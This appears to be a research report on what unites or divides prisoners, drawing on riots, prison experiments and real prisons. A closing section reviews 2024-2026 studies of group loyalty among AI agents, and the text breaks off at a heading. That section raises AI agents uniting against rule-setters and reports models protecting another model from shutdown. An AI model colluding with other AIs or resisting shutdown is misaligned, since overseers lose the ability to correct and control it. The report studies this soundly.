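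Nobody could speak for the whole prison. As many as eight prisoners had two-way radios and competed to be spokesman, talking over one another and sending contradictory messages. One of them assured the governor by phone that no one would get hurt, more than an hour after the attack on Cellblock 4 had begun. The prisoners still produced demands, including a list of eleven on Saturday afternoon that asked for less crowding, better food and visits, more recreation and an end to harassment. All 12 officers taken hostage survived, though prisoners beat, stabbed or raped several of them.

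### Race and the killings

The prisoners at Santa Fe were 53 percent Hispanic, 37 percent white, 9 percent Black and 1 percent American Indian. According to the New Mexico Attorney General, no ethnic group had strong leaders in complete control. Some white prisoners modeled themselves on the Aryan Brotherhood, but small bands of men from every group competed to run the negotiations or joined together for protection. Santa Fe therefore lacked both the factional order of California's prisons and the unity of Attica.

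Black prisoners came closest to acting as a group. About a dozen went to Cellblock 4 early on Saturday, and some of them rescued several men from attackers. Later that day the Black prisoners tried to leave together. An armed prisoner turned them back at one exit, and they escaped through another. On Sunday a large group of Hispanic prisoners chased some of them across the yard, shouting "kill the blacks". The pursuers retreated only when police and National Guardsmen aimed rifles at them. Black prisoners were the smallest of the three main groups, so their cooperation fits the theory that outnumbered groups organize to protect themselves.

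The deaths don't look like the result of a race war, though. The report's list of victims includes 24 Hispanic men, seven white men, one Black man and one American Indian. Hispanic prisoners made up 73 percent of the dead, well above their share of the population, while Black prisoners made up 3 percent. If the largest group had mainly been attacking the smaller ones, Hispanic prisoners should have been underrepresented among the dead. The incident in the yard might have changed these figures a great deal if the guardsmen had arrived later.

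### Lost incentives and informers

Mark Colvin, a sociologist who worked on the Attorney General's investigation, published an explanation of the riot in 1982 and developed it in *Penitentiary in Crisis* (1992). He argues that the most immediate cause of disorder was a change in relations among prisoners, which he traces to the way officials controlled them.

In his account, officials had once secured cooperation by offering jobs and programs and tolerating some illicit dealing, which gave certain prisoners influence that didn't depend on violence. Those prisoners had something to lose and kept others in line. After 1975, new administrators cut back these incentives and relied more on punishment and informers. The influential prisoners lost both their means of restraining others and their reason to do it, and men who wanted standing had to get it by being feared.

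Some details of the riot support him. Felix Rodriguez was warden from 1970 to 1975, and four others held the post over the next five years. By 1980 Rodriguez was deputy head of the corrections department, and the rioters asked to talk to him while demanding that five other officials resign. The prison's work records, which list 398 men as having nothing to do all day, offer weaker support. Most of these men were in protective custody, segregation or the intake dormitory, so the figure is less informative than it seems about how many ordinary prisoners had lost their jobs.

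I think Colvin's argument about informers is the more important half. In what staff called the "snitch game", they threatened to discipline a man unless he gave information. Some staff were careless with what they learned, and investigations often made it obvious who had talked. Prison Legal News' *Descent into Madness*, a review of a prisoner's memoir of the riot, adds that guards falsely labeled many men as informers when the men refused to inform. Colvin wrote in his introduction to the memoir that "inmate solidarity had indeed been eliminated by 1980".

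"Eliminated" is a little strong, given that some prisoners hid officers from the rioters or repeatedly went back inside to carry out the wounded. But the snitch game could well prevent any larger alliance. Suppose an organizer has to tell 50 men his plans, and each has a one in 20 chance of informing the staff. The chance that all 50 keep quiet is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8 percent. With only five men, it is 77 percent. Pressure to inform is therefore a much greater obstacle to slow organizing, like that of Attica's prisoners all summer, than to a few drunk men who make a plan at 10:30 and carry it out three hours later.

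Similar pressure to inform may have helped unite the men in isolation at Pelican Bay, because their years there showed their neighbors that they had refused. At Santa Fe, prisoners could not be sure who had refused, because guards could give a man who had kept silent a reputation as an informer.

Bert Useem, another sociologist, reached a conclusion close to Colvin's in *Disorganization and the New Mexico Prison Riot of 1980* (1985). In the wider debate about protest, many sociologists held that people rebel when they are well organized, because a group with leaders and resources can act on its grievances. According to an older view, people rebel when the ties that normally restrain them break down. Useem argued that Santa Fe supported the older view, since the riot followed years of growing disorganization in the prison, and the rioters were as divided as the prisoners had been beforehand.

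Disorganization explains what the riot was like better than it explains the timing. The prison had been disorganized for some time, and the takeover succeeded that night because a gate was open and the glass broke. The same is partly true of Attica, where a fight became an occupation because of a bad weld.

### What makes a riot occur

In *States of Siege* (1989), Useem and Peter Kimball compared Attica and Santa Fe with riots at Joliet in Illinois, at several prisons in Michigan and at the West Virginia Penitentiary. They argued that riots follow a breakdown of prison administration more than growth in prisoners' power. Signs of breakdown include escapes, inconsistent rules, and open conflict between guards and their superiors. A badly run prison can no longer claim to treat prisoners properly, and its staff are less able to contain a small disturbance.

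Santa Fe fits this description closely. More than three quarters of the correctional staff left in each of the two years before the riot. Eleven prisoners had escaped in December. On the night of the takeover, one officer with four months' experience was responsible for 233 men in three dormitories. Officers had warned their supervisors that the new glass looked weak, and a deputy warden had asked for a sample to test, but nobody had acted by February 2.

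Jack Goldstone and Useem turned this idea into a more general model in *Prison Riots as Microrevolutions* (1999). Goldstone studies revolutions, and the article borrows from theories that explain them by the weakness of the state. A prison, in this view, is a small state with a government, officials and a population. The model lists five conditions that make a riot likely:

1. Outside pressures place demands on the prison that it lacks the resources to meet.
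2. Staff are divided or at odds with the administration.
3. Prisoners have grievances that they consider unjust, beyond the ordinary hardships of a sentence.
4. Prisoners share ideas that justify rebellion.
5. Officials respond to trouble in ways that seem unfair or don't work.

The first three conditions are easy to find at Santa Fe. The prison was overcrowded and facing a lawsuit over its conditions, and its officers started at $765 a month. On February 3, during the riot or just after it, the officers presented a memorandum demanding higher pay, more staff and written policies, among other things. Prisoners complained of arbitrary discipline, and the New Mexico Attorney General describes one form of it that also meets the fifth condition. A few officers would write a man up for an untucked shirt, then write him up again for swearing about it. The disciplinary committee often dismissed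 the first charge and upheld the second.

The fourth condition, an ideology, is much harder to find at Santa Fe. Some rioters said they wanted to get somebody's attention, but that motive is hardly an ideology. The model can still explain the riot if Santa Fe met the other four conditions. Ideology may matter most for unity, though, because shared ideas about who the enemy is give prisoners of different races a reason not to attack one another.

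Useem and Goldstone later tested the approach in *Forging Social Order and Its Breakdown* by comparing two reforms of the 1990s. New Mexico turned several prisons over to private companies, and riots soon followed. New York City's jail complex on Rikers Island, which remained public, adopted reforms that ended years of riots and violence. Useem and Goldstone argue that prevailing theories of prison riots can't account for both outcomes and that a theory centered on the state can. Including a place where riots stopped makes this stronger evidence than another collection of riots would be, but the two systems are very different and were chosen because their results diverged.

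### What unites rioters across race

A breakdown of administration makes a riot possible, but how prisoners act during it depends much more on their relations with one another than on the breakdown. The Attica and Santa Fe prisons both had crowding, bad food and gates that failed, and a few men began each takeover. The table draws on reports by the New York State Special Commission on Attica and the New Mexico Attorney General.

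| | Attica, 1971 | Santa Fe, 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior organization | Religious and political groups that had begun to make truces | Small bands, with no strong leaders in any ethnic group |
| Informers | Prisoners killed two men accused of betraying the revolt | Staff relied on threats to get information, and rioters attacked the protective unit |
| Leadership | Elected representatives and a security force | Rival negotiators with separate radios |
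| Demands | Set out in a manifesto two months earlier, then expanded | Drawn up during the riot |
| Prisoners killed by prisoners | 3 | 33 |

The demands were fairly similar, so deprivation alone does not explain the difference in killing well. Prior organization seems to explain it better. Attica's leaders could rely on the Muslim prisoners to guard the hostages. At Santa Fe, prisoners who wanted to negotiate had no comparable force to stop the killers, and one of them complained over the radio of "lunatics running around".

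Two cases can't rule out other explanations. Rioters at Santa Fe used large amounts of alcohol, solvents and pharmacy drugs, released the men officials considered most dangerous, and knew which cellblock was full of suspected informers. At Lucasville, the gangs were organized and allied across race, yet prisoners still killed suspected informers on the first day, which suggests that organization can hold groups together without protecting men they all despise.

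### Failed strikes and prisons without riots

*States of Siege* covers only prisons that had riots. Even if administrative breakdown preceded every one of those riots, researchers would still need to know how often breakdown occurs without a riot. Suppose that administration has broken down in 210 of 1,000 prisons, and that ten of those 210 have riots while the other prisons have none. Breakdown would then precede every riot, but a prison where it occurred would have less than a 5 percent chance of having one.

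Texas in the 1980s shows that control can fail without producing a famous uprising. Its guards had long used selected prisoners to help control the rest, until *Ruiz v. Estelle* forced the state to change its methods. Marquart (1985), in *Judicial Reform and Prisoner Control*, studied one Texas penitentiary before and after the court order and found that violence rose to new levels among prisoners and between prisoners and guards. *Crowding, Social Control, and Prison Violence* counts 404 stabbings of prisoners by other prisoners across the state in 1984. Homicides more than doubled from the previous high of 12 a year to at least 25, not far short of the toll at Santa Fe. A study of riots would miss nearly all of this violence because the men were killed a few at a time.

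Peaceful protests are even easier to overlook. In 1971, the year of Attica, prisoners at the same New Mexico penitentiary held a work and hunger strike. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *New Mexico prisoners strike for increased rights, United States, 1971* reports that some of them destroyed $65,000 worth of property in an hour and a half, though they didn't attack people. Guards used clubs and tear gas, and the strike ended that day. It failed as a strike, but authorities later indicted several guards for brutality, and Rodriguez began to expand programs for prisoners.

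That strike may be a better comparison for the 1980 riot than Attica is, because it happened in the same prison. Within nine years, prisoners there went from refusing work together to hunting one another with torches. The change fits Colvin's account, since later administrators took away incentives that included the programs that followed the strike. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had recorded which prisoners joined in 1971, and whether Hispanic, white and Black men struck together.

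## Experiments with simulated prisons

Psychologists who simulate a prison can record nearly everything that happens in it and choose the day on which they close a way out. They have run only a few such experiments, with volunteers who could go home. The BBC Prison Study is the most useful of these for this report because the two British psychologists who ran it in December 2001 designed it to find out when prisoners unite.

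### Social identity theory

The study tested social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s. The theory holds that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to and can act for a group as well as for themselves. Tajfel had already shown that a trivial distinction can be enough to create a group. In experiments published in 1971, he and his colleagues divided schoolboys on a pretext, such as which of two abstract painters they preferred. The boys then gave more money to anonymous members of their own group than to members of the other group.

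Members of a low-status group can try to leave it, or they can try to improve the position of everyone in it. The theory predicts that they will act together when:

- they believe they can't move up by their own efforts, so the boundary has low permeability;
- they think the inequality is unfair;
- they think the hierarchy could change, and can picture what might replace it.

According to the theory, prisoners have a reason to act together because they can't become guards. But they usually can't change their race either, so the same reasoning applies to racial groups. The three conditions help predict when a group will act, but not whether that group will include all prisoners or only those of one race.

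Turner later offered a partial answer, arguing that people see themselves as a group when they seem to differ less from one another than from the other people around them. On this theory, a lockdown by race would lead prisoners to identify with their race, while a lockdown of a whole wing would lead them to identify with all prisoners. The theory can therefore explain both racial factions and joint revolts, so a good test would need a prison in which both were possible.

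### Nine prisoners and one promotion

Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam built their prison in a film studio in north London and described the experiment in *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny* (2006). They chose 15 of the 332 men who applied. They sorted the 15 into groups of three with similar scores for racism, authoritarianism and support for social hierarchy, then randomly made one man in each group a guard. The other ten were prisoners, one of whom joined later.

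The guards had keys, a punishment cell, good food and duvets, while the prisoners had shaved heads, flimsy sandals and three-man cells. The guards wrote the rules and chose the punishments, but the researchers banned physical violence.

The researchers told everyone that they had selected the guards for reliability, trustworthiness and initiative. They added that their tests might have missed someone, so the guards could promote one prisoner on Day 3. After that promotion, the researchers announced that nobody else would change groups.

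The chance of promotion to guard affected how some of the nine prisoners behaved, even though there was only one vacancy. One prisoner, whom the researchers call JE, worked hard at his chores and said he wanted to be a guard "because they get all the luxuries". Once promotion was impossible, he and his two cellmates in Cell 2 began planning against the guards. On Day 4, JE threw his lunch plate to the ground and demanded better food, and the others joined in with their own demands. The guards disagreed about what to do until one of them handed over a cigarette, and the three prisoners danced when they were back in their cell.

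Every morning the participants rated how strongly they identified with each group. Reicher and Haslam subtracted each man's rating for the other group from his rating for his own. The prisoners' scores rose over the first six days while the guards' tended to fall, although the guards' decline wasn't statistically significant on its own. The interaction between group and time had an eta squared of .22, which means that the groups' different trends accounted for about 22 percent of the day-to-day variation in individual scores, leaving aside changes common to everyone.

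That is a large effect by the usual standards, but its timing doesn't fully fit the theory, because the prisoners' identification was already rising from Day 2, while promotion was still open. It was particularly high on Day 4, so closing the boundary may well have strengthened it. Hunger, boredom and a few days in the same cell could also have brought the men together.

Reicher and Haslam concede that the promotion may have had other effects, such as making the prisoners distrust the experimenters. They did not run a second prison where promotion stayed open, so they had no comparison. Their analysis covers eight prisoners and five guards who influenced one another all day, so it is effectively a study of one group of prisoners facing one group of guards.

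### The missing test and the trade unionist

Reicher and Haslam had planned to test the effect of legitimacy separately. Three days after the promotion, they were going to announce that the guards and prisoners didn't differ in the relevant qualities after all, but that reassigning anyone was impractical. They never made the announcement, because the prisoners were already challenging the guards, who had shown little sign of deserving their position. Perceived unfairness may therefore have contributed to the revolt, but the study can't show how much.

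The tenth prisoner, an experienced trade union official, arrived on Day 5. The researchers had expected him to help the prisoners imagine a different system, but the prisoners were doing that without him. He treated the heat in the building as a workplace grievance and suggested to a guard that guards and prisoners jointly raise it with the researchers. The guard agreed, and the official then set up negotiations in which guards and prisoners met on much more equal terms.

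This is the closest the study's participants came to an alliance across an official division. The guards and prisoners had unequal food and power, but both groups were hot and could blame the experimenters. Organizers at Attica had similarly used shared complaints to appeal to different religious and political groups.

The researchers withdrew the trade unionist on Day 6. Late that evening the men in Cell 2 broke out and occupied the guards' quarters, and everyone accepted that the guards' regime was over. He can't have created the prisoners' unity, which had already led to the lunch protest. But his departure may have hastened the breakout by removing the main forum for negotiation.

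### The commune

All but two participants then agreed to continue as a self-governing commune. At first, they worked harder than they had under the guards, and several men who had been enemies became friends.

The prisoners who had led the revolt felt pushed aside. They stopped doing their share of the work, then began breaking the commune's rules, and within a day they were plotting against it. The other members had never agreed on what to do with someone who wouldn't cooperate. By Day 8, three former prisoners and one former guard were proposing a harsher regime with themselves in charge. The commune's supporters mostly listened in silence. Reicher and Haslam stopped the study at noon because the study's rules on violence would have prevented the new guards from imposing their system by force.

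Resentment of the guards had united the prisoners, but it gave them no way to settle disputes once the guards had gone. Under Skarbek's governance theory, one would expect trouble at this point. The leaders in Attica's D Yard seem to have understood the problem sooner, since they set up a security force within hours. In an actual prison, men who already belong to a gang don't need to create such a force.

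### The first rebellion at Stanford

The BBC study was partly a response to the Stanford Prison Experiment, which Philip Zimbardo ran in a university basement in August 1971. That experiment is famous for guards who became cruel and prisoners who broke down. Zimbardo stopped it after six days because of this, though he had planned for two weeks. He notes in *Statement from Philip Zimbardo* that dramatic events at San Quentin and Attica followed shortly afterwards.

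On the second day, though, some of the nine student prisoners had resisted by barricading themselves in their cells, according to Times Higher Education's *Re-engaging with the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2018). The guards sprayed them with carbon dioxide from a fire extinguisher and put the ringleader in solitary confinement.

According to Zimbardo's online account of the experiment, the guards then moved three men who had taken little part in the rebellion to a better cell and gave them special food in front of the others. Half a day later, they swapped some of the favored men with some of the rebels without explanation. The ringleaders decided that the favored men must be informers, and the prisoners stopped trusting one another. Former convicts who advised the researchers said that real guards used similar methods, including setting racial groups against each other.

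When one of the rebels asked to leave, the researchers also tried to recruit him as a real informer, offering to stop the guards from harassing him if he reported on the others. He went back and told the other prisoners that nobody could quit. After he left the experiment, a rumor spread that he would return with friends to free the rest, so the researchers put a confederate in his old cell to learn about the plot. Their offer to the rebel resembled the one at Pelican Bay, where informing was the surest way out of the SHU, but the Stanford prisoners had known one another for only a couple of days and had little basis for trust.

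Reicher and Haslam think the Stanford prisoners lost their unity as a group when they came to believe that they couldn't leave. That explanation is plausible, but it is somewhat at odds with their own experiment in London, where prisoners became more united after a way out closed.

The London prisoners could no longer become guards, but they could see that the guards were weak. The Stanford prisoners thought they were trapped, and the guards had just defeated them, so they may no longer have been able to imagine winning. Social identity theory can explain both outcomes by what the prisoners thought was possible. But unless researchers measure those beliefs before the prisoners rebel or give up, they can too easily attribute to the prisoners whichever belief fits the outcome.

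Zimbardo's team also did much to shape events. Before the experiment began, Zimbardo told the guards that they could create "a notion of arbitrariness" and a sense of powerlessness in the prisoners. FORRT's *Stanford Prison Experiment* adds that some prisoners later admitted exaggerating their distress, and that reports of guards behaving fairly received too little attention. The British Psychological Society's *Tyranny revisited* notes that the findings never appeared in a peer-reviewed psychology journal. In 1979, Lovibond and colleagues ran mock prisons in Australia under three different regimes. Guards trained to respect prisoners and involve them in decisions behaved much less aggressively, which suggests that the role alone doesn't determine how a guard behaves.

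### Zimbardo's criticism of the BBC study

Zimbardo was the only one of four reviewers to oppose publication of Reicher and Haslam's paper. According to Swain (2005), in *The changing of the guard*, he argued that the researchers had failed to create the feeling of a real prison and had intervened too often. Above all, he objected to the television cameras. In a commentary the journal printed beside the paper, he called the experiment a "scientifically irresponsible" study made for TV.

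*Debating the psychology of tyranny* (2006), Reicher and Haslam's reply, accuses Zimbardo of confusing the scientific analysis with the television programs. It also argues that he reduced the broad question of when people accept inequality to whether the set resembled a prison. In the original paper, they had already said they weren't trying to simulate a prison, only an institution in which one group had power over another. Turner took their side in *Tyranny, freedom and social structure* (2006), but he had helped create the theory they were testing.

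Both sides have a point about television's effect on the study. Reicher and Haslam argue that nobody could fake his behavior for more than a week, let alone the hormone levels in his saliva, and that a desire to look good on screen doesn't explain why the prisoners changed when they did. In Times Higher Education's *Experiment in using TV as a science lab for research*, they point out that Zimbardo himself called the Stanford study "one of the first examples of reality TV".

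But cameras can change how people behave even if no one is faking. Reicher and Haslam accept that some guards held back because they feared looking like tyrants to the public. One of them, the guard who gave away the cigarette, was a successful businessman with a liberal company. If the cameras weakened the guards, they also made it easier for the prisoners to unite and win. The study may therefore overstate how easily prisoners can overthrow guards who have no audience to worry about.

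The two teams later reconciled. *Dealing with toxic behaviour* (Zimbardo, Haney and colleagues, 2018) describes both studies as valid but "best viewed as one-trial demonstration studies rather than traditional experiments". Neither study had a control group. A controlled experiment on permeability might use 20 mock prisons and keep promotion open in ten of them, but it would need 300 volunteers if each prison had as many as the one in London, and it would cost far more.

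### Why the BBC study barely tested racial division

Reicher and Haslam chose men from different ethnic backgrounds, but only men who scored low on racism. They did this for ethical reasons and to make sure that any bad behavior came from the situation and not from unusually hostile people. The screening also removed most of the prejudice that volunteers might have brought with them, so the absence of reported racial factions is weak evidence that shared confinement can overcome prejudice.

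The other explanations of racial gangs wouldn't predict factions in this prison either, so the result is consistent with almost every theory in this field. Nine men can easily learn one another's reputations. Nobody sold heroin on credit, and the researchers guaranteed everyone's safety. The official record didn't sort the men by race, and none of them had to worry about who would protect him the following year.

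The study shows that prisoners who aren't already divided can quickly develop a shared identity, at least against weak guards. It leaves open whether prisoners who are already divided can come to share a larger identity.

### Sherif's summer camps

Muzafer Sherif, a social psychologist, studied conflict between groups of boys aged about 11 or 12 at American summer camps. In 1954 he and his colleagues took 22 boys to Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma in two groups, which spent about a week there before they met. The researchers then held a tournament with prizes only for the winning group. The boys, who had named their groups the Rattlers and the Eagles, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins.

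Sherif first tried bringing the Rattlers and the Eagles together, but shared meals turned into food fights. He then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a stalled truck that took everyone to pull. After several of these, the hostility faded. Between the end of the tournament and the end of the camp, the share of Eagles among the friends the Rattlers named rose from about 6 to 36 percent, and the share of Rattlers among the friends the Eagles named rose from about 8 to 23 percent.

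These results suggest why a shared complaint may not be enough to unite rival prisoners. Members of two gangs can both hate the food and still avoid each other. Both groups of boys wanted water, and neither could get it alone. The hunger strikers at Pelican Bay had a similar problem, because officials could easily have dismissed a strike by one gang as gang business.

At an earlier camp, in 1949, Sherif had united two groups against a common enemy by arranging a softball game between their combined team and a team from outside. This brought the groups together for a while, but Sherif thought it was a poor solution because it moved the conflict to a larger scale. That may be good enough for prisoners planning a revolt, since they want a conflict with the authorities. A common enemy offers less hope that they will remain friends after the revolt ends, and the BBC commune lasted less than two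 days without its enemy.

The 1949 camp also showed how quickly an official division can change friendships. Sherif let the boys mix first, then split them so that about two thirds of the friends they had chosen were in the other group. Within days, the boys were choosing roughly nine out of ten friends from their new groups. Something similar happened in the jail Michael Walker described, after deputies sorted the men into racial factions.

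The psychologist Gina Perry's *The Lost Boys* (2018) reconstructs a third camp, which Sherif ran in New York State in 1953. His staff secretly damaged one group's belongings, hoping that the boys would blame their rivals. But the two groups talked to each other, and the boys began to suspect the adults. Sherif abandoned the study. If prisoners discover that officials are provoking fights between them, as Weide says happened in California, officials may become the common enemy. Prisoners need to talk across groups to discover this, though, and segregated housing makes that harder.

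Sherif chose white, Protestant, middle-class boys for Robbers Cave so that differences in background wouldn't explain the hostility. His results show that hostile groups can form without any racial difference, but not that a shared task, such as pulling a truck together, would reconcile people with a long history of racial conflict. The boys also had no leaders who made a living from the division.

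### The Maze

Haslam and Reicher later looked for evidence in real prisons. In *When Prisoners Take Over the Prison* (2012), they used cases from Northern Ireland, South Africa and Nazi Germany to argue that a shared social identity helps oppressed people organize, support one another and resist. Two of the prisons, the Maze near Belfast and Robben Island off Cape Town, held rival political groups under one authority.

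The Maze held republicans, who wanted a united Ireland, and loyalists, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom. Until 1976, paramilitary prisoners from both sides had a special status that let them wear their own clothes, avoid prison work and live with their own organizations. The British government then abolished this status for newly convicted men. Republicans refused to wear the prison uniform and wrapped themselves in blankets, and many later smeared their cells with excrement. In 1981, ten of them died on hunger strike.

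Loyalists had lost the same privileges as republicans under the same rule, but the two sides didn't form a common movement. All ten hunger strikers who died were republicans, seven from the Irish Republican Army and three from a smaller group, the Irish National Liberation Army. In December 1980, six loyalists had begun their own short hunger strike to get officials to separate them from republicans. By the time 38 republicans escaped from the prison in September 1983, the two sides were largely living apart.

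The two sides could still deal with each other when it was useful. In the mid-1970s, when the prison still housed them in separate compounds, their leaders met in a camp council to discuss conditions. This looks much more like order among separate factions than a shared identity.

The Maze supports Haslam and Reicher's claim that men who share an identity can endure terrible hardship together, but it counts against the idea that living under the same rules will give them a shared identity. Republicans and loyalists brought their loyalties from outside, as importation theory predicts, and those loyalties affected how they saw the prison. A republican rejected the state that had imprisoned him, while a loyalist could hate the prison and still want that state to survive.

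### Robben Island

The prison on Robben Island treated races differently. The apartheid government sent African, Indian and Coloured (mixed-race) political prisoners there but held white ones elsewhere. Denis Goldberg, who was white and was sentenced to life alongside Nelson Mandela in 1964, served his time in Pretoria. The warders on the island were all white, so race also separated the prisoners from their guards.

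Officials also treated prisoners differently by race. Mandela writes in *Long Walk to Freedom* (1994) that Africans had to wear short trousers, while an Indian prisoner who arrived with him received long ones. Indian and Coloured prisoners got bread, and Africans didn't. Officials didn't give everyone the same diet until 1979.

These privileges might have divided the prisoners, but many of them belonged to movements that had worked across these racial lines before prison, and they campaigned for equal treatment. Official racial sorting therefore doesn't always produce racial factions, even when some groups get better food. We can't tell from Robben Island whether white and Black prisoners would have united, because the government kept them apart.

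The island's political prisoners were divided mainly by movement. The African National Congress (ANC) worked with white, Indian and Coloured allies. The Pan Africanist Congress had broken away from the ANC in 1959, partly over those alliances. Supporters of the two movements argued constantly and kept separate organizations, but they could cooperate on prison conditions. In 1966, men from both joined a hunger strike over food.

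Younger prisoners from the Black Consciousness movement arrived after the Soweto uprising of 1976, and the older movements competed to recruit them. Patrick Lekota, one of their leaders, decided to join the ANC, and another Black Consciousness prisoner attacked him with a garden fork. According to Mandela, the authorities brought charges, but ANC leaders worried that a trial would set the prisoners against each other in public, so they persuaded Lekota not to testify, and the case collapsed.

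## Experiments on group loyalty and grievance among AI agents

Agents from one model family, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, share a developer and a name. Agents from several families working under the same restrictions might divide by family, much as California's prisoners divide by race, or they might unite as AIs against the people who set the rules. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. Researchers have studied agents' group loyalty and their reactions to bad working conditions, but almost always separately.

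In an early prison simulation, *I Want to Break Free!* (2024), Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues paired one AI guard with one AI prisoner, who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. They ran 2,000 conversations with five open-weight models, but two models botched their roles so often that the researchers dropped them. With Llama 3, the prisoner persuaded the guard to grant more yard time in 65 percent of conversations but to allow an escape in only 3 percent, and it usually didn't ask to escape. Abusive language appeared even when the researchers gave the guard no personality. A simulation with a single prisoner can't show whether prisoners would unite, and models have changed a great deal since 2024.

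### Whose wrong answers a model accepts

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people often repeat an obviously wrong answer after hearing everyone else give it. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, adapted his experiment for 12 open-weight models. They used only questions that a model had already answered correctly alone, then showed it the same wrong answer from seven supposed participants. Without group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time. Labels changed that rate:

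| Labels shown | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own family or GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The rise to 17.4 percent with an AI majority was statistically significant, while the rise to 16.4 percent with a same-family majority wasn't. This is weak evidence that models are loyal to AIs in general rather than to their own family, because the two rates are only one point apart. Ten of the 12 models did conform more to their own family. Leaving out a small Llama model that copied wrong answers about 41 percent of the time even without labels makes the family result significant, though dropping a model after seeing the results is a little suspect.

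In the other column, the models heavily discounted a wrong answer from GPT models but did not discount one from humans to any significant degree. The gap between own group and other group was widest for the meaningless colors, at 12.2 points, so these gaps can't be measuring attachment to anything real. The gap was 9.5 points for families and 5.6 points for AIs and humans, which suggests that family was the sharper of those two divisions.

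Most of the effects disappeared when Soffer and colleagues told the models to reason before answering. The other participants were scripted, and each model answered only once, so no alliance could form. A model might also treat a label as a clue to who is reliable, which isn't the same as loyalty.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, measured favoritism more directly. They put 64 agents into two groups and had them divide points between other participants, as Tajfel had done with schoolboys. The agents favored their own group when the other group also consisted of agents, but the favoritism vanished when the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human. One would expect the opposite if the agents saw all AIs as being on the same side. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned a norm of treating humans fairly. The norm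 was fragile, because the favoritism persisted when agents were unsure whether they were dealing with a human.

### Factions in mixed groups

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment most like a prison yard, because it mixed model families and let the agents talk. Each group had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five open-weight families. In one game, they had to elect a leader with three quarters of the votes. In another, they voted repeatedly to remove members until only a few remained. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. The group won or lost together, so no agent gained by favoring its own family.

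The researchers looked for clusters of agents that followed one another's votes, then scored how well the clusters matched the labels. A score near 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect match. Without labels, the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.08. With true family names, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.53 in the election and from 0.55 to 0.76 in the removal game. When the researchers gave every agent a false family name, the factions mostly followed the false names, and color names also produced factions.

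The factions hurt the groups' performance. On average, groups with labels used 30 percent more rounds and 55 percent more tokens, the chunks of text that models produce, than groups without them, and their success rate was 81 percent instead of 96.

The agents seem to use family names much as prisoners use race in Skarbek's theory, as an easy way to sort strangers. But these agents had no debts to collect and nothing to fear from one another. A simpler explanation, though only an inference, is that agents choosing among a dozen similar candidates need some reason to pick one. They use the family name, but each family then favors a different candidate, and the group splits. If so, the factions are a failure of coordination and provide little evidence about loyalty. The experiment also left out closed models, such as Claude and Gemini, and covered only text games with nothing at stake.

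Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, found that agents playing human characters also depended on visible cues. The agents accepted wrong answers more readily from characters like their own, and this preference faded when the researchers removed the character descriptions.

### Help for members of the same family

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested five newer commercial models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers were all affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude, or with Anthropic's fellows program. They created seven situations in which one agent could help or comfort another, such as by giving up its place in a queue for computing time. Claude helped or comforted the other agent in 38 percent of cases, and the other models did so in 27 to 32 percent.

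Among the leading models, Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than those from other families, while Grok treated other Groks worse than it treated models from other families. Averaged across the situations, the difference was at most 13 points.

For Claude, the label again mattered more than the model behind it. In one situation, Claude shared resources with a GPT agent labeled as Claude 51 percent of the time, but with a Claude agent labeled as GPT only 15 percent of the time. Its explanations usually didn't mention the label. When the other agent was labeled as Claude, it mostly said that sharing was efficient. When the label named any other model, it mostly said that it had to focus on its own task. As with Weide's gang members, an agent's explanation of a choice is poor evidence of whether group membership affected that choice.

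Cassel and colleagues also found that Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted a subordinate in 43 percent of cases but supported a struggling equal in only 14 percent. A joint protest would depend on support between equals. But the study covered only pairs of agents, and its results could reflect either concern for another agent or a general habit of being helpful.

Cassel and colleagues review earlier studies that give mixed evidence of solidarity among AIs. In one, all eight leading models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown. In another, most models sent less money to AI partners than to human ones in trust games.

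### When favoritism costs something

An agent that divides points between two others gives up nothing by favoring its own group. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) changed this by letting agents keep points for themselves. Chen ran about 4,400 small societies, most with eight agents in two arbitrary groups, using 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the models that responded strongly to labels, a group label alone made a difference of about 6 points out of 10 when agents gave up nothing by being generous, and about 2 points when they did.

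The agents' favoritism then depended on how they had seen their groups behave. After ten rounds of play, this history added 3.5 to 8 points of favoritism on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. When Chen scripted a history in which an agent's own group favored the other side, the agent on every model also favored the other side.

Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points almost evenly after playing with one another. But when Chen showed them a scripted history of favoritism, Astra and Sonnet favored their own group by more than 5 points, and Opus by less than 1. Agents like these may be unlikely to start a division between groups, but they may still join one that already exists.

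Chen also tested persecution, in which another group spent five rounds excluding an agent's group, blaming it and taking its points. Persecution had no general effect on how much agents favored their own group, though GPT-4o favored its group more and GPT-5.1 favored its group less.

Many agents left the persecuted group when they could join another. Chen added a neutral third group and deducted 3 of an agent's 10 points for switching. Every agent running on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or Astra gave up the points to leave, as did 30 to 72 percent of those on several other models, including some that had said they would stay. This fits social identity theory's account of permeable group boundaries.

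By contrast, when Chen offered agents that had not been persecuted a free move to a richer or poorer group, eight of the 15 OpenAI models never accepted. The models were evidently more willing to move to escape mistreatment than to join a richer group. However, the persecutors in these societies were other agents, not an authority over everyone, and all the agents in a society ran on the same model.

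### Overwork and political statements

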